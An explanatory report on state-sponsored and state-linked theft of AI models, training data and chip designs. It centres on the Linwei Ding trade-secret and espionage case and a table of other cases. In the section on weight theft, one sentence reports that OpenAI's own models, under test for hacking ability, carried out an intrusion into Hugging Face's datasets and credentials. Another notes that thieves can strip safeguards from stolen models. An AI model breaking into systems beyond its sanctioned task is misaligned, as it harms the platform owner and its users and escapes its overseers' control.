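# State-Sponsored Theft of AI Models and Training Data Through Partnerships and Foreign Investment

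## What can be taken from an AI developer, and when is a state behind it?

State-sponsored theft of AI means taking AI models, training data or the engineering knowledge behind them on a government's orders, with its money or with its knowing support. The accusations come mostly from the United States and American companies and mostly concern China, whose officials reject them. The theft can happen through hacking and spying or through ordinary business, such as a joint research project, a supplier with access to a data centre, or a foreign investor with a contractual right to see a company's records.

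Claims on this subject range in weight from court findings to unproven criminal charges, allegations by governments or companies, and fears. Many of the most prominent claims are allegations or fears.

### What there is to take

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training uses examples to adjust those numbers repeatedly until the model gives useful results. Developers of closed models keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model's answers, while developers of open-weight models publish the file.

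Closed weights are the obvious target. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect them, reasoned that weights are the product of everything expensive in developing a model, including computing power, data and research. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A thief who has the weights avoids those costs and needs only the architecture, which is the structure that the weights fit into, and computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights file itself. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word-pieces that models process. (RAND converts this to $0.0065 per word, which must be a slip for per thousand words.)

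The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that a thief could also remove a stolen model's safeguards and would face none of the legal or commercial pressure that keeps a legitimate developer careful (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

A thief who copies a model does not gain the ability to build the next one. The stolen file holds the result of training but very little about how the developer got there, such as which data it used, in what order, with which settings, and after which failed attempts. The thief can adapt the model by training it further, but falls behind again when the victim finishes a successor. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. If that is right, anyone can already download something nearly as good, and stealing a closed model that is on public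 sale would gain a rival months, rather than the "potentially years of technological advantage" that *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns theft could erase. Stealing an unreleased model could gain more.

Some kinds of training data are more useful to a thief than others. Raw data is text, images and code gathered in bulk. RAND notes that developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they rarely have exclusive control of it. Stealing it mostly saves the thief the labour of collecting and cleaning it. Labelled data is made up of examples that people have marked with the right answer, such as scans on which a radiologist has marked the tumours. It takes expert time to produce and is harder to replace. Human-feedback data is people's judgements of a model's answers, which developers use as a reward signal to refine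 the model's behaviour. It is much smaller than the raw data and reflects a company's own choices about how its model should act. To use any of these, the thief still needs the computing power and skill to train a model. The theft of medical records or user conversations also harms the people in them, whether or not anyone trains a model on the data.

A competitor can learn more from source code and training methods than from weights, although it cannot run them as a finished product. If it learns how a leading laboratory prepares its data, and which ideas the laboratory tried and dropped, it can apply that knowledge to every later model, provided it can pay for the training. Code and methods are also harder to guard. Frontier weights fill terabytes, and a developer can watch for a transfer of that size. RAND observes that the architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer",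 and many more employees need to know it.

Some code reveals less than other code, though. In March 2026 the developer Anthropic accidentally exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error, according to the machine-written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The leak exposed proprietary technology but involved no theft. The code shows a rival how Anthropic built a product around its model, but it reveals much less than the model itself would.

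Developers train large models on thousands of specialised chips wired into clusters. The designs for these clusters cover the chips, the network that joins them and the software that divides a job among them. Such designs are at issue in the US case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. They take longer to put to use than anything else on this list. Whoever holds a chip design still needs a factory able to make the chip, software to run it and engineers who can find out why the first version fails, and all that takes years. The designs are worth most to a company or government that already has a chip programme and is stuck on problems the victim has solved.

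The last thing that can be taken is a model's outputs, which any customer can collect. Training another model on them, which is called distillation, imitates the original's behaviour without obtaining its weights or methods. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports that US security agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to how China-based companies use it.

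### Theft and lawful transfer

Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), a trade secret can be almost any financial, business, scientific or technical information, including designs, methods, programs and "compilations". The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

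Closed weights easily qualify as a trade secret. A company would have a harder time claiming a public web page in its training set, although it might argue that its selection and cleaning of a billion such pages is a compilation with its own value. The law also requires the owner to take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, so a developer that leaves a valuable file where anyone can download it may lose trade secret protection for it.

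Misappropriation of a trade secret takes two main forms. The first is acquiring the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone got it by improper means. The second is disclosing or using the secret without consent, after getting it improperly or while knowing that it came with a duty to keep it confidential or limit its use. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage, and breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break one. They do not include reverse engineering (taking a lawfully obtained product apart to see how it works), working out the secret independently, or any other lawful way of getting it.

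The part about duties matters most for partnerships. A partner can receive a secret properly, under a contract that limits its use to the joint project, and misappropriate it a year later by using it elsewhere.

A great deal of AI knowledge crosses borders without being stolen. Companies license technology for a fee, researchers publish papers, and developers release model weights. Bengio and colleagues list Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba among those that have released weights, and note that nobody can recall the copies afterwards. A foreign ministry that downloads an openly released model has not stolen it, even if the ministry benefits greatly.

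Misappropriation can be hard to identify when a company hires an engineer from another developer. The engineer brings skill and experience, as everyone expects, but may also remember the architecture of an unreleased model, which the old employer is entitled to keep secret. Misappropriation is fairly clear when the engineer has copied files, but rarely when the information was carried in memory. A transfer that involves no misappropriation can still be illegal on other grounds, for instance if it breaks an export control, a rule that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad.

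### Five degrees of state involvement

Suppose somebody has misappropriated a trade secret and the benefit went abroad. Whether a foreign state was behind it is a separate question, and "behind" can mean several things. Jason Healey, then at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, faced the same trouble with cyberattacks. Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, proposed a spectrum of state responsibility in place of a yes or no. It ranges from "state-prohibited" to "state-integrated", as TaoSecurity's *Spectrum of State Responsibility* (2012) summarises it. For AI theft a shorter scale will do:

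1. Ordered. An agency tells someone what to take.
2. Paid for. Public money funds the taking, and the officials who release it know what it buys.
3. Encouraged through a talent programme, a government scheme that recruits experts, often from abroad, with money or posts. Nobody gives an instruction to steal, but the rewards go to people who arrive with valuable knowledge.
4. Tolerated. Officials know about the taking and let it continue.
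5. Merely beneficial. The state gains, and nothing shows that it knew.

A theft is state-sponsored if a state ordered or paid for it. A theft that a talent programme encouraged is state-sponsored only if officials knowingly supported the theft itself, not just the recruitment. Anything weaker is state-linked, a term that is uninformative unless the writer specifies the link. The European think tank interface counts everything on Healey's scale from "state encouraged" upwards as state-backed, so its label includes cases that this report would call only state-linked.

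Evidence of one degree of state involvement does not establish a higher degree. For example, an engineer might copy design files, apply to a talent programme back home, found a company there and win a grant from a city fund. The application would show that the engineer wanted the reward. Acceptance would show that officials wanted the engineer's expertise, but they may not have known about the files. The city fund may have given many other start-ups grants on the same terms. The state would benefit from the company, as it would from almost any successful technology company. To show that the state ordered the theft, investigators would need different evidence, such as a message naming the files, a payment tied to their delivery, or a witness.

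Chatham House (2026), the London policy institute, studied the hackers and contractors who serve Russian aims in the war on Ukraine. It found that public evidence often shows them acting in line with the state's objectives but includes no direct sign that the state tasked them. Threat-intelligence teams at Google and Microsoft classify such groups by observable features, such as targets, timing and shared tools, and avoid asserting a chain of command unless the evidence is overwhelming. A group may also work under close state direction in one operation and independently in the next.

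International law sets a high threshold for holding a state responsible for private conduct. A state is responsible for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction and control, and the International Court of Justice has read "control" to mean effective control of the conduct. A looser test of "overall control" exists for organised groups in armed conflict. Chatham House explains that paying a group, suggesting targets to it, knowingly tolerating its activity or gently encouraging it from a distance does not by itself amount to effective control. Most of the five-step scale therefore falls below the threshold. The Chatham House analysis concerns cyber operations, but the rules on state responsibility are general, and a talent programme seems unlikely to meet the test more easily than a paid hacking crew.

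The US criminal statute, as reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, defines economic espionage as the theft of a trade secret by someone who intends it to benefit, or knows it will benefit, a foreign government, one of that government's agents or a "foreign instrumentality". An instrumentality is any body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates, so a state-owned company or laboratory can qualify. The prosecutor has to prove the thief's state of mind, but not that the government ordered the theft, paid for it or knew of it. People regularly misread a conviction for economic espionage as a finding that the state sent the thief.

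Official statements need the same careful reading. In September 2026, three US agencies declared that six Chinese companies had run distillation campaigns against American models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). This supports describing the campaigns as "likely tolerated" at most, and the allegation concerns model outputs, not weights. An earlier White House memo, quoted by PC Gamer, blamed foreign entities "principally based in China". Those words describe where the entities are based and don't amount to an allegation that the Chinese government gave them orders. The Chinese embassy called the accusation slander.

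David Shedd, a former acting director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, has alleged state direction. He told a congressional committee in June 2026 that China had "orchestrated" a campaign to steal secrets through cyber espionage, human intelligence, academic collaboration and commercial investment (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). Even if he is right about the campaign as a whole, that would not establish who directed any particular theft. At the same hearing, John Yang, head of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, called for a targeted response, "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". Other critics warned that an indiscriminate response would also target students and researchers of Chinese descent and private Chinese companies, and would undermine US security.

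### Has anyone stolen a leading model's weights?

Bengio and colleagues state that no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, though intruders had breached leading AI companies in other ways, including by infiltrating Microsoft's email systems. No government, court or developer appears to have confirmed a case in the year since.

The best-known breach of 2026 involved no state. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, disclosed an intrusion that affected internal datasets and service credentials. ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* recounts that the intrusion came from OpenAI's own models, which OpenAI was testing for hacking ability.

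The baseline from Bengio and colleagues covers only the theft of weights, which they treat as separate from leakage. RAND's study therefore does not contradict it by counting one leak, and arguably a second, of a model that ranked among the best of its day. The study refers to models from Meta, in 2023, and the French company Mistral, in early 2024, and the leaked copies cannot be recalled. The distinction between theft and leakage is less clear in law, because someone who leaks a secret in breach of a duty of confidence has misappropriated it. Neither leak is evidence of state involvement.

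The clean record is somewhat reassuring, but less than it looks. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. A company that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and an intelligence service that learns of a theft may not want to reveal how. A state that steals a model can run it in private. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and well-resourced attackers, the class described by RAND's top security level, SL5. However, terabytes of data are hard to move unnoticed, and a stolen model sold openly might be recognised.

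## What did the case of the Google engineer Linwei Ding establish?

*United States v. Ding* produced the first jury verdict of economic espionage over AI technology, but the trial judge overturned it within seven months. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied internal documents about the supercomputers on which the company trains its models. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco found that he had stolen trade secrets, and that he had intended or known that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the second finding for lack of evidence and kept the first. Ding's remaining conviction, which he is appealing, is for stealing trade secrets, though many accounts still call him a convicted spy.

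### What he copied and how it left Google

Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, in May 2019. According to The Epoch Times' *前Google工程师窃取AI机密案 法院撤销7项罪* (2026), he worked on software that helps graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips most widely used for AI) run more efficiently. The job gave him access to confidential material on Google's data centres and their hardware.

Ding copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs to a personal cloud account, none of which required hacking. Prosecutors dated the first upload to 21 May 2022 and the last to 2 May 2023, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets for Chinese*. Google had systems meant to detect such transfers but did not notice these until December 2023.

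Reports of how much Ding took vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports that the government counted 1,255 documents, totaling about 14,000 pages, and said that 105 of them contained trade secrets. The "more than two thousand pages" in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* are presumably those 105 documents. A figure of more than 500 files comes from the pretrial charges.

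The secrets fell into seven categories, all about hardware and the software that runs it. They covered the design and workings of Google's GPU systems and its own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units. They also covered the software that lets the chips communicate and carry out tasks, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and the SmartNIC, a network card Google designed to move data quickly inside such a supercomputer. Some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

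These documents might shorten the work of building a machine to train a Google model, but nobody could run one with them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), prosecutors said the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process".

### Two companies, an incubator and a talent programme

In June 2022, within weeks of the first upload, the chief executive of a young Chinese technology company emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer. Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023, while still a Google employee, and prosecutors say he joined meetings there to raise money for the company, in which he held 20% of the stock. Prosecutors also alleged that a former intern swiped Ding's badge at Google's offices at some point while he was in China.

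By early 2023, Ding was setting up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and serving as its chief executive. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and that only ten people in the world could do it. According to prosecutors cited by Business Today (2026), company documents described plans to replicate Google's computing platform and upgrade it for China's needs.

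Ding's biggest audience was at an event run by MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm. The firm invests in Chinese technology start-ups and runs programmes for entrepreneurs, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). In November 2023 Ding pitched at its Demo Day, the main event of its biannual incubator camp, according to The Wire China (2026), whose reporter attended the trial. Google locked him out of its network after learning that he had presented publicly to investors in China.

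MiraclePlus was not a defendant, and the jury did not have to decide whether the firm knew about the documents in Ding's cloud account. The US government later sanctioned both MiraclePlus and Zhisuan, in October 2026, but its decision is not a court finding.

Most of the evidence linking Ding to the Chinese state dates from the same autumn. Ding cited China's national AI policies in his presentations to investors. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he planned to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". The Justice Department also said the trial evidence showed that he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and working with them on custom chips.

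In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the documents from his cloud account to his own laptop. Prosecutors said he then lied to an investigator who asked whether he had Google documents on his personal computer.

### The two offences

Prosecutors brought two charges for each of the seven categories of secrets, one for economic espionage under section 1831 of title 18 of the US Code and one for ordinary theft of trade secrets under section 1832. The two offences cover the same acts but require proof of different things.

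| | Economic espionage (§1831) | Theft of trade secrets (§1832) |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Knowingly stealing, copying, uploading, downloading or passing on a trade secret without authorisation, or receiving or possessing one known to be stolen | The same |
| Whose benefit | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one | Anyone except the owner |
| State of mind about the benefit | Intends it or knows it will follow | Intends it |
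| Kind of benefit | Any | Economic |
| Harm to the owner | No proof needed | Intends it or knows it will follow |
| Link to commerce | No proof needed | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or intended for it |
| Maximum for a person, per count | 15 years and $5 million | 10 years and $250,000 |

A prosecutor can prove theft or espionage without showing that anyone benefited. For both offences, the defendant must have had the required state of mind when committing the act. An engineer who takes files in March to enrich himself, and first thinks of a government customer in October, commits theft in March. He can commit espionage only through something he does with the files in October or later.

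### From the indictment to the verdict

The first indictment, in March 2024, contained four counts of theft and none of espionage. Prosecutors expanded it to the full 14 counts in February 2025.

Ding asked Judge Chhabria to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that espionage requires a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, and that he had never disclosed the secrets to anyone. At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria indicated that he would probably let the charges proceed but said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

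He denied the motion in June 2025. He held that section 1831 does not require a foreign government to have had any part in the theft, and that the word "espionage" in its title does not add such a requirement. The section does not require disclosure either. He read "benefit" broadly enough to include a reputational, strategic or tactical advantage, partly because Congress wrote "economically benefit" in section 1832 and just "benefit" in section 1831. Other trial judges are free to disagree, but the text supports his reading.

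The ruling favored the prosecution up to this point, but Chhabria was much less persuaded by the evidence. He accepted that the charges could go to trial based on an internal memo, which described how Ding's company was marketing its services to public universities and municipal governments. Prosecutors also had two broader theories, that Ding knew about China's AI initiatives and that he meant to advance the country's goals in AI. Chhabria found it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the government, "as opposed to benefiting himself through an opportunity" that the government offered. He warned that to use those theories, prosecutors would have to prove a benefit to the government itself, not just to China as a country.

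The trial ran for 11 days in January 2026. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. The defence said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google's confidentiality labels were incoherent. Fondo also told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. "The government is asking you to speculate," he said in closing, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

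The jurors took three hours to convict on all 14 counts, and the theft convictions have stood so far. A jury verdict sets no precedent, but this jury accepted that a company can give many of its own employees access to a document and still keep it a trade secret. That should interest other AI developers, who also have to let large numbers of engineers read internal documents.

### Why the judge acquitted him of espionage

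In February, Ding's lawyers asked for an acquittal or a new trial. A judge can acquit after a guilty verdict only if the evidence was too weak for any rational jury to find every element of the offence proven beyond a reasonable doubt.

At two hearings, in May and June, Chhabria repeatedly raised the timing of the evidence. The uploads had ended by the spring of 2023, and the evidence of plans involving Chinese state bodies began around September. He said he found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April "based on what he did in September or October", according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

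Trial prosecutor Casey Boome argued that the jury could infer Ding's earlier plans from his later conduct. Ding was promoting his relationships with Chinese state bodies in November 2023, and Boome said it would be "remarkable" if no rational juror could conclude that he'd had the idea months before. At the June hearing, Boome went further and said a jury could find that Ding had conceived the plan by May 2022. The judge had already called the inference from November back to the previous spring "too great a leap".

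The prosecutors' other approach was to argue that the December downloads were also theft, describing the uploads and downloads as separate instances of the same crime. This would have largely solved the timing problem, because by December Ding did have plans involving the state. Chhabria did not see how "moving the stuff he already stole to a different medium" could be theft, and he told prosecutors that they had never argued to the jury that it was. Fondo said that they could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences".

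In June the judge rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, as Law360 reported. On 29 June he upheld the theft verdicts, refused a new trial and left the espionage counts for later. He wrote that prosecutors had offered "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). That intent was enough for section 1832, but it also fully explained the theft without involving a foreign government, which weakened the espionage counts.

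Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August. He wrote that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government affiliations, or that Ding meant to hand secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. The evidence suggested only that between September and December 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Chhabria called the case "the rare criminal trial" in which the government wins a conviction without sufficient evidence on one element (Miller, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, 2026).

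By this reasoning, the talent application carries little weight, although it was prominent in the government's case. Ding applied more than six months after the last upload, so the application is poor evidence of what he wanted while he was copying. It is also what an ambitious founder would write to a government offering support, whatever he thought of that government.

### Was the judge right?

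Judges are supposed to defer to juries on questions of intent. People seldom announce their intentions, so jurors routinely infer them from conduct, and later conduct is often the best evidence available. A judge reviewing a verdict has to read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that won.

The best argument for the jury's verdict rests on the word "knowing" in section 1831. Prosecutors had to prove only that Ding knew his theft would help the Chinese government, not that he was trying to help it. Someone setting out to build an AI supercomputer business in China can probably guess that public bodies will be among the customers, and Zhisuan later courted universities and city governments. Ding's wish to make money from the government doesn't help him much, because a contractor who sells a city a supercomputer for profit still knows that the city benefits. Chhabria accepted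 in 2025 that a plan to serve government bodies could count as an intended benefit, though he was only deciding then whether the charges could go to trial.

So the acquittal has to rest on timing, where the defence has a strong argument. The government's theory was that Ding, while uploading, already planned for Zhisuan to succeed by partnering with the state. But by the Justice Department's own chronology, he was discussing a job at someone else's company in June 2022 and was founding Zhisuan only by early 2023. Zhisuan therefore did not exist for roughly the first seven months of copying. Ding might have had the idea earlier, or had similar plans for the first company, but those possibilities don't prove the government's theory beyond a reasonable doubt.

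It is also a problem to rely on what Ding must have known about the Chinese market. If a general awareness that the state buys a lot of computing is enough to prove espionage, then almost anybody who steals technology for a Chinese start-up is guilty of it, and the separate offence of theft is largely redundant in such cases. Congress presumably wanted espionage, the 15-year offence, to require something more specific.

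Ding's incompetence seems to have helped him too. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) conclude that timing and even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent to benefit a foreign government. This makes sense, because it is hard to believe that Ding had a long-range plan for a foreign state to profit from the documents when he seems to have had only a vague idea of how to profit from them himself.

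The judge is less convincing when he doubts that the December downloads could be a separate crime. Both sections list downloading a trade secret without authorisation, and possessing one known to be stolen, as separate ways of committing the offence. Prosecutors could have argued that Ding committed espionage by keeping and downloading stolen files in December 2023, when he had government customers in mind. They would still have had to prove he knew that those files, and not just his services, would benefit a state body, but the months between the uploads and the plans would no longer have mattered. According to Chhabria, they never made that argument at trial, and they could not add it afterwards.

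The acquittal looks right on the case the jury heard. The evidence might still have supported a conviction if prosecutors had argued possession, and the next prosecutor with similar facts will know to do so.

The evidence that the Chinese state was behind the theft is even weaker. No reported evidence shows that an official ordered the copying, paid for it or knew about it. The Shanghai programme may have encouraged Ding to bring his expertise to China, but he applied after the copying was over. There is also no reported evidence that the documents reached anybody who used them, and so no sign that the state benefited. The case is state-linked only in the sense that Ding later sought money and business from the state.

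### The sentence, the outdated accounts and the appeals

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay just over $189,000 in restitution and a fine, reported as $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) and $25,000 in Business Today. The prison term is about a tenth of the maximum for one of his seven theft counts. In January, a senior Justice Department official had said that Ding's conduct put American "technological leadership and competitiveness at risk".

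Ding is still described as guilty of economic espionage partly because the Justice Department's announcement of the verdict, which was accurate when published, has no note of his later acquittal of that charge. VOA Chinese's October 2026 report on the sanctions was already wrong when published, because it described him as convicted of economic espionage two months after the judge had acquitted him.

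Some reports of the acquittal overstate what prosecutors had to prove. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributes the ruling to prosecutors' failure to prove that Ding "was working for China", and Law360's summary refers to proof that he "intentionally colluded" with the Chinese government. Prosecutors had to prove only intent or knowledge, a lower standard than either of those, and they failed to do so.

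Ding was appealing his conviction as of 19 October 2026, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The government can also appeal his acquittal on the espionage charges, but when the acquittal came out, the Justice Department had not said whether it would. Because Chhabria acquitted Ding after the jury had found him guilty, an appeal court could restore the jury's espionage findings without a new trial. To do so, it would have to conclude that a rational jury could have found the intent or knowledge that Chhabria considered unproven.

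## What other thefts linked to states are on record?

Besides Ding's case, a few public cases involve the theft of AI or closely related technology and some suggestion that a foreign government was involved. In those that led to convictions, the link to a state is partial or missing. The strongest claims of state direction come from security companies, government agencies and leaked documents, and no court has tested them. None of the cases involves the weights of a leading model.

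The table grades each case on the scale from "ordered" down to "merely beneficial". The last two rows are accusations against the United States.

| Case | Asset | Link to a state | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple engineer | Designs and hardware for self-driving cars | None shown; planned to join a Chinese company | Pleaded guilty; 120 days in prison |
| Weibao Wang, Apple engineer | Self-driving source code | None shown; left for a company with a foreign parent | Charged; went to China |
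| Guangzhi Cao, Tesla engineer | Self-driving source code | None shown; left for a Chinese company | Civil suit, settled |
| Professor Lee of KAIST, South Korea | Research data on a sensor for self-driving cars | Encouraged, through a Chinese talent programme | Convicted; two years in prison |
| North Korean remote workers | Files of a defence contractor that builds AI equipment | State allegedly ordered the job fraud; not shown to have ordered this theft | Charged |
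| UNC6508, a hacking group | Research, including on AI | Google links the group to China; degree unspecified | Alleged by Google |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI engineer | Conversations in an executive meeting room | Saudi contacts alleged; no state accused of directing him | Charged; pleaded not guilty |
| US National Security Agency (NSA) and Huawei | Source code and executives' communications | Ordered, according to leaked NSA documents | Reported by newspapers in 2014 |
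| NSA and a university in Xi'an | Research and network data | Ordered, according to Chinese authorities | Alleged by China in 2022 |

### Engineers who left for rival carmakers

Some of the first prosecutions over AI involved self-driving cars, because their software has to recognise what is on the road, predict how it will move and plan a route through it.

Xiaolang Zhang joined Apple as a hardware engineer in 2015. In April 2018, he asked to make a long visit to China to help his sick mother and said he planned to work for XPeng, a Chinese electric car maker. According to Fortune (2022), Apple's security staff found that he had moved 24 gigabytes of data to his wife's laptop, including a 25-page document with schematics of a circuit board for a self-driving car. Cameras had also recorded him taking circuit boards and a server from the laboratory. NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced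 to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets* reports that officers arrested him that July at San Jose airport, where he was about to board a flight to China on a last-minute ticket.

Zhang pleaded guilty in 2022 to one count of trade-secret theft. He received 120 days in prison and three years of supervised release, and had to pay $146,984 in restitution, according to The Verge Today's *Apple Car engineer handed 120-day prison sentence for stealing trade secrets*. XPeng has said it was not involved in the case, according to Electrek's *Former Apple engineer takes plea deal for stealing self-driving trade secrets*.

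The allegations against Weibao Wang, a software engineer on Apple's self-driving project, are more serious because they concern the software itself. *Ex-Apple Employee Charged With Stealing Self-Driving Technology* (Hope, 2023) reports that he faces six counts of theft or attempted theft, and that the material listed includes Apple's "entire autonomy source code". According to the indictment, he accepted a job at a US-based subsidiary of another company in November 2017 but stayed at Apple until April 2018, Just Auto reports. He left San Francisco for China within hours of a search by law enforcement. He faces up to ten years in prison on each count, according to Quartz, if the United States can ever extradite and convict him.

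In March 2019 Tesla filed a civil suit against Guangzhi Cao, an engineer on its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, alleging that he had copied the system's source code to a personal cloud account before leaving for XPeng. Cao admitted uploading files but denied stealing them. They settled in 2021, and Cao paid Tesla an undisclosed sum. Tesla did not sue XPeng, which denied any involvement.

The public evidence about China's role establishes only that all three men left for, or planned to join, companies with Chinese ties. It does not show that an official asked for the files, paid for them or knew about them. Wang's indictment came from a US task force set up to keep sensitive technology away from hostile states, so officials evidently worried about where the code would end up. But prosecutors charged ordinary theft rather than economic espionage.

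A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and The Cipher Brief, a US national-security publication, lists "legal compulsion over Chinese nationals" among the resources of China's intelligence services. Some analysts would therefore argue that the line between a Chinese company and the Chinese state is thin. Legal compulsion is a good reason to worry about what could happen to stolen code once it is in China, but it is not evidence that the state was involved in the theft.

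Engineers also take files to domestic rivals, with no foreign government involved. Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving project in 2016 and soon joined Uber. He later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, more than four times Zhang's sentence, but President Trump pardoned him before he served it.

### The professor in a Chinese talent programme

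The South Korean case has a much better documented link to a state. The professor, whom the Korean press identifies only by the surname Lee, taught electrical engineering at KAIST, one of the country's leading science universities. From February 2017 he also co-directed a joint programme in Chongqing, China. That May the Chinese government selected him as a foreign expert under the Thousand Talents Plan, its best-known scheme for recruiting scientists from abroad, according to Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court Confirms 2-Year Prison Sentence for KAIST Professor*.

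The Korea Times' *Two-year prison term upheld for KAIST professor who leaked autonomous tech* (2024) reports that Lee passed 72 files to professors in China between November 2017 and February 2020. The files included research data on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light and helps a self-driving car locate nearby objects. Lidar data is useful for building an AI system, but it is not a model or a model's code.

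In 2021, the first court gave him a suspended sentence, partly because the research had produced no immediate economic results, according to Asia Business Daily. The newspaper also reports an accusation that a Chinese university paid him several hundred million won (a few hundred thousand dollars). An appeal court sent him to prison for two years in February 2024. The Korea Times' *KAIST accused of leniency to professor who leaked LIDAR tech to China* (2024) reports that the court noted he had never told KAIST about his profits from research under the Thousand Talents Plan. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence that May. The two years were for fraud and embezzlement as well as the leak.

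The espionage charges against Ding failed because he did not apply to a talent programme until months after his last upload. Lee, by contrast, was already in one when the leaks began, or joined it that same month (Asia Business Daily gives both dates), so the programme's rewards may well have influenced what he did.

It is less clear whether Chinese officials knew that the files belonged to KAIST. The best evidence would be Lee's contract with the programme, which might show whether China was paying for his time and expertise or for specific data, but he refused to give it to the court, according to Education Roadmap's *Professor Jailed For Leaking Sensitive Technology To China*. On the public evidence, the state encouraged him to bring his knowledge to China and may have paid for what he brought. The theft is therefore state-linked, but calling it state-sponsored would require proof that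 officials knowingly supported the leak.

### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea places programmers in jobs at foreign companies under false identities and takes most of their pay. In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against one network, which had allegedly used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote jobs at more than 100 US companies. The employers mailed laptops to US addresses, where accomplices kept them running so that workers abroad could log in and appear to be in the country.

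One of the companies was a California defence contractor that develops equipment using AI. Prosecutors say that someone overseas used this access between January and April 2024 to open the contractor's files without authorisation, and that some of the technical data was subject to US export controls on military technology.

If the charges are right, the North Korean state was behind the employment fraud, which exists to earn it money. Its role in the theft of the files is less clear. The state may have wanted the contractor's technology, or a worker hired for the salary may have found something valuable and copied it. The FBI has warned that such workers sometimes steal code and hold it for ransom, which would fit the second explanation. The announcement did not mention any instruction to target AI.

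Estimates of how common these workers are come largely from security companies. CrowdStrike, a US firm, reported in 2025 that it had found them at more than 320 companies over twelve months, an increase of 220%, which implies about 100 the year before. CrowdStrike counts cases that its own analysts detect, so the total rises when it gains customers or looks harder, and its analysts had good reason to look harder that year. The figure is evidence that the scheme is large, but it can't show that the scheme tripled in a year. It also covers jobs of every kind, few of which may have involved AI.

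### What hackers are after

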